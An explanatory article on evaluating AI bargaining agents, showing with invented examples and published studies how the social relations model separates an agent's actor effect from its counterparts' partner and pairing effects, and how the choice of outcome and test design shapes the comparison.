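# Separating an AI agent's own contribution from its counterpart's in interaction outcomes

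## Why one agent's record depends on whom it met

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. Agents can bargain with each other over a price or a contract, and anyone choosing between agents will want to compare how often each one closed a deal, on what terms, and how often the bargaining ended in a dispute. Every result depends partly on the other party, so a fair comparison requires working out how much the other party contributed. The *focal agent* is the agent whose own contribution is being estimated. Its *counterpart* is the other party, which may be a second AI agent, a person or a scripted program.

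Some invented numbers make the problem concrete. Suppose counterparts come in two kinds, easy and hard, and any ordinary agent closes 90% of its negotiations with the easy kind and 50% with the hard kind. Agent A happens to meet easy counterparts 80% of the time. Its *deal rate*, the share of its interactions that end in agreement, is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%. Agent B meets easy counterparts only 20% of the time and closes 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50 = 58%. Add an agent C that really is better than the other two:

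| Agent (invented) | Closes with easy | Closes with hard | Share of easy counterparts | Overall deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 80% | 82% |
| B | 90% | 50% | 20% | 58% |
| C | 95% | 60% | 20% | 67% |

A and B behave identically, and A would also close 58% if it were in B's position. The whole 24-point gap between them therefore comes from the *partner mix*, the proportions in which an agent meets different kinds of counterpart. C even finishes 15 points behind A despite doing better than A with both easy and hard counterparts.

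### Two agents and a price

The simplest case is a buyer and a seller haggling over one item. Each has a *reservation price*, which is the most the buyer will pay or the least the seller will accept, and neither knows the other's. In another invented example, the buyer's is $100 and the seller's is $70. Any price in between leaves both better off than walking away. Negotiation researchers call that range the zone of possible agreement, and its width, $30, is the *surplus*. If the two settle on $80, the buyer gets $20 of the surplus and the seller gets $10. If they fail to settle, both get nothing.

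Sometimes there is no surplus. If a buyer will pay at most $60 and a seller needs at least $70, at least one of them would lose money at any price, so no deal is the right result. A dispute is a different kind of failure, and it can follow a good deal. For example, the buyer refuses to pay, saying the goods came late, the seller denies it, and the two cannot settle it themselves.

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) built a bargaining game for language models on these ideas of price and surplus. They describe whether the available deals close as a property of the pair, because it depends on both agents' strategies.

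We would like to know the agent's *disposition*, meaning a stable tendency that shows across many counterparts and situations, such as opening with a high price or giving ground quickly. People, at least, do show such tendencies when they negotiate. Elfenbein, Curhan and Eisenkraft (2023), in *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners*, put negotiators in groups of four, had each one negotiate with every other, and coded what they did. The negotiators' behaviour was largely consistent from one counterpart to the next. They also drew moderately consistent behaviour out of the people they faced.

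An agent's next counterparts will differ from its previous ones, so only the part of its record that comes from its own disposition helps predict its future results. For a firm deciding whether to give an AI agent a class of purchasing contracts, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) puts first the question of how much value the agent captures relative to a theoretically rational party. The firm will be using the agent with its own suppliers. If agent A's 82% came from a run of easy counterparts, the firm is getting a 58% agent and will find out only later.

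### The parts of a score

Write $y_{ij}$ for the score of agent $i$ when it meets counterpart $j$. The score could be a deal rate over many meetings, a share of the surplus, or the number of threats that $i$ makes. Then

$$y_{ij} = m + a_i + p_j + r_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

The score of $i$ with $j$ is the sum of the average over everybody, the *actor effect* of $i$, the *partner effect* of $j$, the *relationship effect* of $i$ with $j$, and chance. The actor effect is how far $i$'s scores lie above or below average across its counterparts. The partner effect is how far $j$ raises or lowers the scores of those who meet it. The relationship effect is whatever is specific to $i$ facing $j$ after accounting for the actor and partner effects. Psychologists call this the social relations model. Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2020), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of a social relations structural equation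 model*, write it almost identically for one person's judgment of another, except that their relationship term includes chance.

The order of the subscripts matters because $y_{ij}$, $i$'s score with $j$, can be quite different from $y_{ji}$, $j$'s score with $i$. The psychologist David Kenny, who did much to develop the model, gives the example in *Social Relations Modeling Information* (1998) that Sandy may trust Mark more than Mark trusts Sandy.

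Now average $i$'s scores over every meeting it had:

$$\bar{y}_i = m + a_i + \bar{p}_{(i)} + \bar{r}_{(i)} + \bar{e}_{(i)}$$

Here $\bar{p}_{(i)}$ is the mean partner effect of the counterparts that $i$ met, weighted by how often $i$ met each one. It is part of $i$'s average even though it has nothing to do with $i$'s conduct. In the invented example, if the population is made up almost entirely of agents like A and B, with as many easy counterparts as hard ones, the overall average is 70 and the partner effect is +20 for easy counterparts and −20 for hard ones. A's mean partner effect is then 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20 = +12, and B's is −12. Both actor effects are zero, so A's average is 70 + 0 + 12 = 82 and B's is 70 + 0 − 12 = 58.

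Explaining agent C's record takes every term except chance. Over an even mix of easy and hard counterparts, C would close 77.5% of deals, so its actor effect is +7.5. Adding that to the average and the partner effects gives 97.5% with easy counterparts and 57.5% with hard ones. C actually closes 95% and 60%, which leaves relationship effects of −2.5 and +2.5. Its record is then 70 + 7.5 − 12 + 1.5 = 67, where −12 and 1.5 are the partner and relationship effects averaged over C's mix. The sum is too high with easy counterparts because a deal rate cannot exceed 100%. An agent with an actor effect of +15 would come out at 105% with them. For percentages near the floor or the ceiling, the sum is an approximation, and the relationship term absorbs the error.

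More data does not remove the effect of the partner mix. After 1,000 negotiations each, chance would move A's and B's deal rates by a point or two, and the 24-point gap would remain. With more meetings, the chance term shrinks, but the mean partner effect settles at a value determined by the mix.

The effects are also relative to a population. If 80% of all counterparts were easy, the average score would be 82, and the partner effect would be +8 for easy counterparts and −32 for hard ones. A and B would still score 82 and 58, and the difference between any two agents' actor effects would not change as long as there were no relationship effects. But the average itself would be different, so a claim that an agent is, say, ten points better than average needs to specify the pool of counterparts.

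An agent's mix of partners can also reflect its own choices. *Individual differences in negotiation* (Elfenbein, 2021) lists five ways in which two negotiators shape each other's behaviour and results, the first of which is that they select each other. An agent that is good at finding easy counterparts owes part of its high average to that skill. A firm should probably count this skill if the agent will pick its own suppliers, but not if the firm will assign them.

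Real models can produce a reversal as sharp as the invented one. Bergemann and colleagues had five language models from 2025 bargain in every combination of buyer and seller over the same 600 listings. In 200 of the listings there was no surplus, and a sensible seller would refuse any price below its minimum. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had the worst rate of any seller, selling below its minimum in 2.30% of these cases, averaged over the five buyers. Against one buyer, OpenAI's o3, its rate was 11.5%.

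Each pairing covered the 200 listings, so GPT-4.1's 11.5% rate of bad deals when selling to o3 amounts to 23 deals. Its 2.30% rate across the 1,000 negotiations with all five buyers also amounts to 23, so all of its bad deals as a seller were with o3. Without o3 in the pool of buyers, GPT-4.1 would have no bad deals and would move from the worst of the five sellers to a tie for the best.

Because every seller met every buyer equally often, plain averages are enough to estimate the terms of the sum; uneven pairings would need more careful estimation. In the rates Bergemann and colleagues report, the average seller made a bad deal in 1.10% of the no-surplus negotiations. GPT-4.1 did so in 2.30%, so its actor effect is +1.20 points. Sellers facing o3 averaged 5.00%, so o3's partner effect is +3.90 points. Adding both effects to the average gives 6.20% for GPT-4.1 selling to o3, but the actual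 rate was 11.5%. The remaining 5.30 points are relationship effect and chance.

If the 200 negotiations were roughly independent, chance would rarely turn an expected 12 bad deals into 23, so most of the difference probably comes from the pairing. Bergemann and colleagues find the pattern consistent with o3 pressing weaker sellers into irrational deals that stronger sellers resist. That would also explain why adding the two agents' separate effects predicts the outcome badly, since GPT-4.1's weakness does no harm until a buyer presses it. A single negotiation per pair would not have allowed even this rough judgment. As Back and Kenny (2010) point out in *The Social Relations Model*, telling a relationship effect from error takes at least two observations of the same pair.

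Evaluators usually test negotiating agents by having one language model bargain with another and recording the outcome. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, which introduces a test called TERMS-Bench, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the counterpart in this setup is a black box with unspecified preferences, so the outcomes mix the agent's competence with the variability of its counterpart. They say this also makes it impossible to trace a bad result to a particular failure of reasoning.

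### Three questions that get confused

*Social Relations Model* (Locke, 2016) describes four possible explanations for A's trust in B. Everyone in the group may trust everyone (the average), A may be a trusting sort (the actor effect), most people may trust B (the partner effect), or A may trust B in particular (the relationship effect). The same four could explain a concession, a threat or a failed deal. Setting the group average aside leaves three questions about any one agent, and people often ask one but answer another.

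The actor effect is how the agent behaves in general. When the outcome is a behaviour, Back and Kenny's everyday word for this effect is "habit". One reassuring result for o3 as a buyer is that it paid more than its own limit in only 0.10% of the no-surplus negotiations.

An agent's partner effect is its influence on how its counterparts behave. For o3, this looks very different from its own record of following instructions. Sellers who faced o3 broke their own limits in 5.00% of cases, against 0.40% for the next buyer on the list. An evaluator who checked only whether o3 follows its instructions would pass it and miss its effect on other agents. The owner of o3 cares mainly about o3's own compliance, but somebody about to send a selling agent to deal with it should look at its partner effect.

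A common mistake is to count events per negotiation without recording who did what. For example, if a hypothetical agent D makes a threat in 5% of its negotiations, its counterparts make one in 25%, and the two never threaten in the same negotiation, a log that records only "a threat occurred" gives D a rate of 30%. That is six times the rate at which D itself makes threats. It also doesn't measure how often D provokes them, because counterparts who threaten everyone would produce the same log.

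The relationship effect is how well an agent suits a particular counterpart. Of the three effects, it is the most easily mistaken for a general trait, because a single pairing is the easiest test to run. If two agents are scored against the same counterpart, its partner effect drops out of the difference between their scores. That difference still includes the difference in their actor effects, the difference in how well each suits that counterpart, and chance. GPT-4.1 looks like a reckless seller when o3 is the only buyer, but flawless when the only buyer is any one of the other four.

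Some evidence suggests that the pairing of two language models affects outcomes beyond the general tendencies of either model. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), models mostly closed more deals with opponents from their own family. GPT-4o did so in four of five markets and two Gemini 1.5 models did so in all five, but GPT-4o mini was the exception. Partner effects alone probably don't explain this pattern, because if GPT models were simply easy to deal with, the Gemini models should have done well with them too. These models are old, and newer ones may well differ.

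Negotiators remember their last meeting, so researchers cannot measure how much a pairing matters by having the same two people repeat a negotiation from scratch. Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues (2018), in *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, avoided this problem by using twins. While one set of twins negotiated with a series of counterparts, their co-twins negotiated elsewhere with the counterparts' co-twins. In the economic results, the particular pairing explained more of the variation than the negotiators' individual differences did. In the subjective results, individual differences explained more than twice as much as the pairing. These proportions can't be assumed to hold for AI agents, but they do suggest that the balance between the agent and the pairing can change with the outcome one chooses to record, even within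 the same set of negotiations.

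## Choosing the outcome to record

The choice of score determines how agent $i$'s score with $j$, $y_{ij}$, relates to $j$'s score with $i$ in the same negotiation, and that relationship determines which effects an evaluator can estimate. The table assumes a *round robin*, in which every agent meets every other agent.

| Kind of outcome | Examples | The two parties' scores | What a round robin can show |
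|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Deal or no deal, a dispute, total surplus | Always equal | One general effect per agent |
| Fixed-sum | Shares of the surplus in a completed deal | Add up to a constant | One effect per agent, with the sign reversed for its counterparts |
| Own | Each party's threats, concessions or breaches | Free to differ | Separate actor and partner effects |

### Shared outcomes

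If A reaches a deal with B, then B has reached a deal with A. Whatever A adds to its own deal rate it therefore adds to its counterparts' deal rates as well, so its actor effect and its partner effect are the same number. Call that number the general effect, $g_i$:

$$y_{ij} = m + g_i + g_j + s_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the effect specific to the pair. Suppose A and B close 90% of their negotiations and the average pair closes 75%. The extra 15 points could come from A, from B or from a good match between them, and no number of further negotiations between the same two agents would show which. The social relations model therefore has no unique solution when each person belongs to only one pair (*A Dyadic IRT Model*, 2019).

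In a round robin of $n$ agents, add up $i$'s scores with its $n-1$ counterparts and call the total $S_i$. It contains $m$ and $g_i$ $n-1$ times each, plus the general effects of everybody else. Since the effects of the whole group sum to zero, everybody else's sum to $-g_i$. The pair-specific terms also sum to zero for each agent, so, leaving chance aside, $S_i = (n-1)m + (n-2)g_i$, and

$$g_i = \frac{S_i - (n-1)m}{n-2}$$

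Four new agents have these invented deal rates: AB 0.9, AC 0.8, AD 0.6, BC 0.9, BD 0.7 and CD 0.6. The mean is 0.75, so $(n-1)m$ is 2.25.

| Agent (invented) | Sum of its three rates | Minus 2.25 | Divided by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3 | +0.05 | +0.025 |
| B | 2.5 | +0.25 | +0.125 |
| C | 2.3 | +0.05 | +0.025 |
| D | 1.9 | −0.35 | −0.175 |

B's plain average is 83.3%, only 8.3 points above the mean, while its effect is 12.5 points. They differ because B never meets itself, so its counterparts are on average a little worse than the field. This happens even in a complete round robin, and dividing by $n-2$ corrects for it. With two agents the divisor is zero, which is the single-pair problem again. With three agents the formula works, but the mean and the effects fit any three scores perfectly, so it takes at least four agents to show whether one pair is unusual. The six invented rates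 fit exactly (B and D, for example, give 0.75 + 0.125 − 0.175 = 0.70), but real ones would not.

Plant breeders have long faced the same problem, because a cross has two parents and one harvest. *Concept of General and Specific Combining Ability in Relation to Diallel Crossing Systems* (Griffing, 1956) sets out analyses for experiments that cross the lines in a group with one another. *Exercise in Analysis of GCA and SCA* (Mumm, 2023) works through an example with seven potato lines and their resistance to a virus, using a formula equivalent to the one above. The crosses averaged 40.38 on the resistance scale, and the six involving line 5 summed to 401.39, so line 5's general effect is (401.39 − 6 × 40.38) / 5 = +31.8. Its cross with line 2 did about 9.5 points better than expected from the two lines' general effects, but across the whole experiment the pair-specific effects were not statistically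 significant. A breeder could safely choose good lines and ignore how they were paired, but GPT-4.1's bad deals with o3 suggest that an evaluator of negotiating agents can't safely ignore pairings.

D's effect of −0.175 means that deals are rarer when D takes part. It doesn't show whether D refuses reasonable offers or makes offers that others reasonably refuse, and neither would a larger round robin. *Modeling Asymmetric Relationships from Symmetric Networks* (Rozenas, Minhas and Ahlquist, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with three warring factions. A and B have each made peace with C but are still fighting each other. Perhaps A wanted peace and B refused, or the reverse, or neither wanted it.

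Rozenas and his co-authors model each side's willingness as a separate hidden quantity, with an agreement only when both sides are willing. They applied the method to investment treaties between countries from 1990 to 2012. Countries with faster growth were no more willing to sign than others, but other countries were more willing to sign with them. The method assumes that the same measured factors affect willingness in the same way on both sides. Rozenas and his co-authors also set the correlation between the two sides' unexplained willingness to zero, because estimates of it are unreliable. Zero correlation looks doubtful for agents that react to each other's messages. An evaluator with transcripts can simply look at who rejected what. In the bargaining game of Bergemann and colleagues, for example, every offer, rejection and exit is logged as a separate action by one party.

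Adding effects directly to deal rates works badly near 0% or 100%, as in the earlier example of easy and hard counterparts. The usual remedy is to add effects in *log-odds*, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which have no floor or ceiling. On this scale, going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, and going from 90% to 95%, which halves the failures, adds 0.75.

Applying the same formula to the log-odds of the six invented rates gives a mean of 1.24 and effects of +0.13 for A and C, +0.76 for B and −1.03 for D. The order of the agents stays the same, and two agents like B would close 94% of their negotiations with each other, where simple addition gives 100%. But the fit is no longer exact. The model predicts 72.5% for B with D instead of 70%, so a small relationship effect can appear or vanish with the choice of scale. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, and they occur in real data. GPT-4.1, for example,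 made no bad deals as a seller to four of its five buyers. The evaluator then has to fit a model to the counts, as *Dyadic Reciprocity as a Function of Covariates* (2020) does with a version of the social relations model for proportions.

### Fixed-sum outcomes

In a completed deal over one price, the buyer's and the seller's shares of the surplus add up to one. Suppose every agent plays both roles equally often, so that the average share is one half. Writing out both scores, adding them and leaving chance aside gives

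$$(a_i + p_i) + (a_j + p_j) + (r_{ij} + r_{ji}) = 0$$

When we sum this over all of $i$'s counterparts, the relationship effects sum to zero and the terms $(a_j + p_j)$ sum to $-(a_i + p_i)$. This leaves $(n-2)(a_i + p_i) = 0$, so $p_i = -a_i$ when there are more than two agents. An agent that takes ten points more than average leaves its counterparts with ten points less, so there is only one number to estimate per agent.

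The same reasoning holds when buyers and sellers have different averages. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, sellers took 62.9% of the surplus on average and buyers 37.1%. As a seller, o3 took 77.0%, an actor effect of +14.1 points. Its buyers therefore kept 23.0%, 14.1 points below the buyer average. A scorecard that lists both "surplus captured" and "surplus conceded by counterparts" would count the same result twice. The shares also can't show whether o3 pressed hard or its buyers gave in easily. Finding that out requires a record of each side's offers.

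### Own outcomes

When the scores of the two parties are free to differ, a round robin yields both effects. Suppose three new agents make threats at these invented rates:

| Who threatens (invented) | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 17% | 12% |
| B | 7% | – | 6% |
| C | 7% | 11% | – |

A makes threats in 12% of its negotiations with C, and B does so in 6%, so A's actor effect is 6 points higher than B's. C threatens B in 11% of their negotiations and A in 7%, so B's partner effect is 4 points higher than A's. Since actor effects sum to zero, as do partner effects, such comparisons give actor effects of +4 for A and −2 each for B and C, and partner effects of −1 for A, +3 for B and −2 for C, relative to a mean of 10%.

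B and C are equally inclined to make threats, but B's plain average threat rate is 6.5% and C's is 9%. C's is higher because C negotiated with B, who draws threats from everybody, while B did not negotiate with itself.

Recording conduct also reveals differences that a total can hide. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), groups of three traded coloured chips that each player valued differently. Groups of people and groups of GPT-4o agents created similar total surplus. But people tended to propose swaps of roughly equal numbers of chips, while the language models often offered more chips than they asked for, and other players seldom rejected their proposals. Programs built to maximise their expected gain created the most surplus, and other players rejected many of their proposals. Every group contained only one type of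 player, so their conduct may change in mixed groups.

### Deal rate and surplus given a deal

A buyer choosing an agent will usually care about how much surplus it can expect. A failed negotiation yields none, so

$$E[\text{surplus}] = P(\text{deal}) \times E[\text{surplus} \mid \text{deal}]$$

An agent's share of the surplus in closed deals and its rate of closing deals both matter, and ranking agents by one can give a different order than ranking them by the product of the two. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 language models on the same negotiations with scripted counterparts. Where a surplus existed, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 took 72.1% of it in the deals it closed, compared with 69.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But GLM-5.1 closed 95.1% of those negotiations and Opus 4.6 closed 99.3%, so Opus 4.6 took more overall, 69.4% to 68.6%. The margins of error overlap on both measures, so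 the two models seem about equal.

Training can raise an agent's share of the surplus in completed deals while sharply lowering the proportion of deals it closes. Bergemann and colleagues trained open-weight Qwen3 models to imitate transcripts of a stronger model bargaining with itself. Before this training, the 14-billion-parameter version, as a seller to GPT-4.1, closed 97.3% of the feasible deals and took 39.4% of the surplus in them, or 38.3% across all feasible negotiations. Afterwards it closed only 49.3%. The trained sellers' share in completed deals was between 51% and 68% at every price level, so this model can have taken at most about 34% across all feasible negotiations. Recording only completed deals would therefore show a large improvement, even though the model was earning less overall.

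Averaging over completed deals only rewards any agent that walks away from hard cases. In another invented example, agents F and G get the same 50 easy and 50 hard negotiations, all with a surplus. Each agent takes 60% of the surplus when it closes an easy negotiation and 30% when it closes a hard one.

| Agent (invented) | Easy deals closed | Hard deals closed | Average share, completed deals | Average share, all 100 |
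|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 50 | 40 | 46.7% | 42.0% |
| G | 50 | 5 | 57.3% | 31.5% |

Among completed deals, G looks 10.6 points better than F, but it brings in a quarter less overall. The evaluator gave them identical cases, but excluding failures made the mix uneven again, since hard cases make up 44% of F's completed deals and 9% of G's.

Scoring every failure as zero fixes this only when a surplus exists, because when there is none, the right result is no deal. In the tournament of Bergemann and colleagues, a third of the listings had no surplus, so a pair that made no mistakes would close 67% of its negotiations, while a pair that agreed to everything would close 100%. An evaluator who knows both sides' price limits should therefore record each agent's deal rate where a surplus exists, the surplus it gets when it makes a deal, and how often it agrees to a price outside its own limit.

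After the imitation stage, Bergemann and colleagues trained the models further by reinforcement learning. The reward gave zero for surplus both when a model rightly walked away and when it accepted a losing deal. After this training, the share of no-surplus negotiations in which the 8-billion-parameter seller sold below its minimum to OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 0.25% to 6.50%.

Outside a laboratory, a firm knows its own limit but rarely its supplier's, so it can't tell which refusals were right. It can still give two agents the same cases and check whether one closed deals within the firm's limit that the other refused.

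### Disputes

A log that records only whether a dispute occurred gives a single outcome shared by both agents. In the invented threat-rate example, if at most one agent makes a threat in any negotiation, the rates at which "a threat occurred" are 24% for A with B, 19% for A with C and 17% for B with C. The formula for shared outcomes gives general effects of +3 for A, +1 for B and −4 for C. Each is the sum of the agent's actor and partner effects. B's +1 looks unremarkable, although B makes fewer threats than average and draws the most.

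To separate the two, the evaluator has to record each party's acts. Three are especially useful:

- **First threat.** This distinguishes an agent that starts a conflict from one that answers in kind. Among negotiations that contain a threat, exactly one party made the first, so this is a fixed-sum outcome. The evaluator should also record whether each party made any threat at all.
- **First breach.** This is the first failure to do what the deal required, such as a late delivery or a missed payment. It needs evidence from outside the conversation, since each party may say that the other broke the deal first.
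- **Refusal to settle.** An unsettled dispute is like an unsigned peace treaty, because either side may have held out. The log needs each settlement offer and who rejected it. The terms matter too, since turning down a derisory offer can be as correct as refusing a price below one's minimum.

Recording which party committed each act distorts the results when agent B provokes others, because B can look well behaved, as o3 did, while its counterparts look aggressive. Counting only first threats removes retaliation for earlier threats, but B might provoke a first threat with insulting offers or long delays that nobody coded. In a round robin, the provocation appears in B's partner effect, if the evaluator calculates it. In uneven pairings, an agent that often meets B will be recorded making threats it would not have made elsewhere. Averages can't show how much blame B deserves for any one of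 those threats.

The number of disputes also depends on which deals an agent made. G closed few hard deals, so if hard deals go wrong more often, G will have fewer disputes per deal than F even if both behave identically after signing. A fair comparison of the two agents uses separate dispute rates for easy and hard deals.

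## Arranging who meets whom

Separating actor from partner effects for the three threatening agents required a full round robin. An evaluator can arrange the meetings in other ways, some of which need far fewer runs, but the arrangement determines which effects the evaluator can separate. The table compares six designs for a hypothetical test with five scenarios, each run ten times, so most pairings take 50 runs.

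| Design | Who meets whom | Runs | What the scores can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin, roles swapped | 8 agents, all pairs, both roles | 56 × 50 = 2,800 | Actor, partner and relationship effects |
| Block design | 4 buyers with 4 sellers | 16 × 50 = 800 | The same effects, within each role only |
| Fixed panel | 8 agents with the same 3 counterparts, both roles | 48 × 50 = 2,400 | Differences among the 8 agents against that panel |
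| Scripted counterpart | 8 agents with one program, both roles | 16 × 50 = 800 | Differences among the 8 agents against known rules |
| One agent, many counterparts | 1 agent with 400 counterparts, once each | 400 | The agent's average with that population |
| Self-play | 8 agents, each with its own copy | 8 × 50 = 400 | The sum of each agent's actor and partner effects |

### Round robins and blocks

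In a round robin of eight agents, each one buys from each of the other seven. That makes 8 × 7 = 56 *ordered pairs*, where A buying from B and B buying from A count separately. At 50 runs per pair, the total is 2,800 runs. For own outcomes such as threats, the evaluator can then estimate each agent's actor effect and partner effect separately as buyer and as seller. Repeating each pairing also lets the evaluator separate relationship effects from chance.

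Swapping roles matters because the role itself affects the result. Based on the average shares in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, an agent that only sold would look about 26 points greedier than an identical agent that only bought.

The number of runs in a round robin grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. At 50 runs per ordered pair, a ninth agent adds 16 pairs, or 800 runs, and a pool of sixteen agents needs 12,000 runs in total. The results show only how these agents deal with each other, not with anyone outside the pool.

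In a *block design*, every member of one group meets every member of another. Four buying agents and four selling agents make 16 pairs, which need only 800 runs at 50 per pair. All the buyers face the same sellers, so their plain averages can be compared directly, without the correction that a round robin needs because no agent meets itself. The design doesn't show how a buyer would do as a seller, but that matters little to a firm whose purchasing agent will never sell anything.

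### Eight models, however many runs

The 2,800 runs in the round robin are plenty of data for some questions, such as which of these eight agents to choose. Each agent takes part in 700 runs, so if it closes about 75% of its deals, chance alone moves its measured deal rate by only about 1.6 points.

But people often use such a test to make claims about AI agents in general, or about a type of agent, and then the number of models matters far more than the number of runs. Suppose four of the eight are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and each closes more deals than any of the other four. There are 70 ways to choose four models out of eight, so a label unrelated to bargaining would match the top four by chance one time in 70. More runs would not lower that probability.

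The same limit applies to averages. Take a shared outcome such as deal or no deal, where each run includes the general effects of two agents. Leaving relationship effects aside, the variance of the average over a round robin, as an estimate for models in general, is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}) \approx \frac{4\sigma_g^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{N}$$

where $n$ is the number of models, $N$ is the number of runs, $\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation of general effects across models, and $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation due to chance in a single run. Here are some invented values, with $\sigma_g$ = 5 points and $\sigma_e$ = 43 points, which is about right for a deal rate of 75%:

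| Models (invented) | Runs | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,800 | 3.6 points |
| 8 | 28,000 | 3.5 points |
| 16 | 2,880 | 2.6 points |

Running ten times as many negotiations barely reduces the error, whereas doubling the number of models reduces it by more than a quarter. The original 2,800 runs give about as much information about models in general as 140 negotiations would if each used two freshly drawn models, so the *effective sample size* for this question is about 140.

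### A fixed panel

In a fixed panel, every agent under test meets the same few counterparts. With a panel of three, each new agent takes 3 × 2 × 50 = 300 runs, and that number doesn't rise as more agents join. Comparisons between agents are then free of partner effects, but they still depend on how well each agent suits the panel.

That fit can determine how agents rank. Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents*, trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to reach its goals in conversation without wasting words. They compared four versions: the untrained model, the same model told to be concise, one trained on feedback from a larger model, and one trained with their method, TACT. In TACT, two copies of the larger model suggest revisions to what the small model said, and a simulated reply helps choose between them.

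The test was SOTOPIA, a collection of role-played social situations in which each party has a private goal. Another language model rated the version under test from 0 to 10 on how far it had reached its goal. Each cell gives the average over all 450 situations, then over the 70 hardest.

| Version | Partner: untrained Qwen | Partner: Llama-3.1-8B | Partner: its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.33 / 3.46 | 4.99 / 3.40 | 4.58 / 3.73 |
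| Told to be concise | 4.69 / 3.86 | 4.68 / 3.59 | 4.77 / 3.84 |
| Trained on feedback | 4.96 / 3.69 | 5.55 / 3.37 | 5.25 / 2.99 |
| TACT | 5.61 / 4.37 | 5.81 / 3.90 | 6.03 / 4.21 |

TACT came first in all six comparisons, but the order below it changed. Across all situations, the instruction to be concise raised the untrained model's score from 4.33 to 4.69 with a Qwen partner and lowered it from 4.99 to 4.68 with a Llama partner. A test with only one of these partners would have missed this reversal. On the hard situations, the version trained on feedback beat the untrained model with the Qwen partner but came last with the other two partners.

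Some of these swaps mean little. The untrained model with an untrained Qwen partner appears to be the same pairing as the untrained model with its own copy, yet the two scores are 4.33 and 4.58. Unless the procedures differed, scores can move by a quarter of a point with no change of partner. In that case, the 0.03-point gap between the untrained model and the version trained on feedback on the hard situations with Llama is meaningless. The reversal over the concise instruction is probably real, since the gap moved by 0.67 points.

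The size of TACT's lead also depended on the partner. Across all situations, it beat the next-best version by 0.65 points with the untrained Qwen, by 0.78 with its own copy and by only 0.26 with Llama. TACT's training partner was a copy of the model being trained, which may partly explain this. An evaluator who uses a panel should choose counterparts like those the agent will meet, and publish each one's score as well as the average.

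### A counterpart that follows known rules

The panel can also be a program. In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues gave the simulated counterpart a private price limit, an urgency between 0 and 1, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. The agent under test sees none of these. In each round the program handles the agent's offer as follows:

1. It never accepts an offer beyond its own limit. For any other offer, the chance of acceptance rises with how good the price is, with its urgency and as the deadline approaches. It also depends on how the agent has been conceding.
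2. If it doesn't accept, it may walk away, but only after several rounds and only if the latest offer is beyond its limit.
3. Otherwise it makes a counter-offer, moving part of the way from its last price towards its limit.

For example, a neutral seller with an urgency of 0.5 might have a last price of $100 and a limit of $70 (invented prices). Before random noise, it moves 0.12 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 26% of the way to its limit, so it lowers its price by $7.80. It concedes less if the agent has just conceded a lot. If the measure of the agent's recent concessions is 0.1, the mildest version of the program subtracts 5 percentage points, which reduces the concession to $6.30, and the harshest subtracts 14, which reduces it to $3.60. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then puts the decision into words, but it can't change the price.

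The program has six versions, which Zhang and colleagues call families. Four of them differ in how strongly the program reacts to the agent's recent offers and whether its messages give honest clues to its stance. Candid and Taciturn react weakly, while Expressive and Strategic react strongly. Of these four, only Candid and Expressive give honest clues. The other two are stress tests. Stochastic has noisy prices and unreliable messages, and Adversarial bargains hard and applies pressure.

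Each of 13 language models played 1,800 episodes, for a total of 23,400. For each family there were 100 episodes with an ordinary surplus, 100 with a surplus and a more urgent counterpart, and 100 with no surplus. Within each hundred, the model was the buyer in half the episodes and the seller in the other half, and it opened the bidding in half of the episodes in each role. Every model got the same price limits, hidden traits and random draws.

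When a surplus existed, twelve of the thirteen models reached a deal more than 90% of the time, so the deal rate barely distinguished them. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro did so most often (99.9%) but took only 52.2% of the surplus, 17 points less than Claude Opus 4.6. The weakest model, the much older GPT-4o mini, took 18.9%, less than half the 38.7% taken by a simple program that conceded 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer. When there was no surplus, only one model agreed to a deal, in one episode out of 600.

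All 13 models took less of the surplus from the two core families that gave honest clues than from the two that gave none, mostly by one to six points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to warm messages leading the models to concede too much.

Because the rules are known, the evaluator can also compute nearly optimal play and investigate why a model falls short of it. Zhang and colleagues repeated episodes after telling the models the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance. Even with this information, GPT-4o mini still had 98% of its original gap to optimal play, so its main problem was using the information rather than inferring it.

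Zhang and colleagues report that each model's bargaining style varied much less across the six families than styles varied between models. The published scores for ten of the models, in episodes with an ordinary surplus, show a similar pattern. GLM-5.1 came first or joint first with all six families, and GPT-4o mini came last with all six. Rankings in the middle varied more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was third with the Strategic family and seventh with the Stochastic family, but with 100 episodes per family the margins of error are about ±5 points, so chance could account for much of that difference.

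Case difficulty mattered more. Zhang and colleagues sorted the episodes into five bands of difficulty. In each of the four easier bands, the ranking correlated with the overall ranking at 0.92 or above. In the hardest band the correlation was 0.62, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first to fifth.

The six families are also six settings of one program that share the same rules for accepting, walking away and countering, so stability across them is weaker evidence of a disposition than stability across six unrelated counterparts would be.

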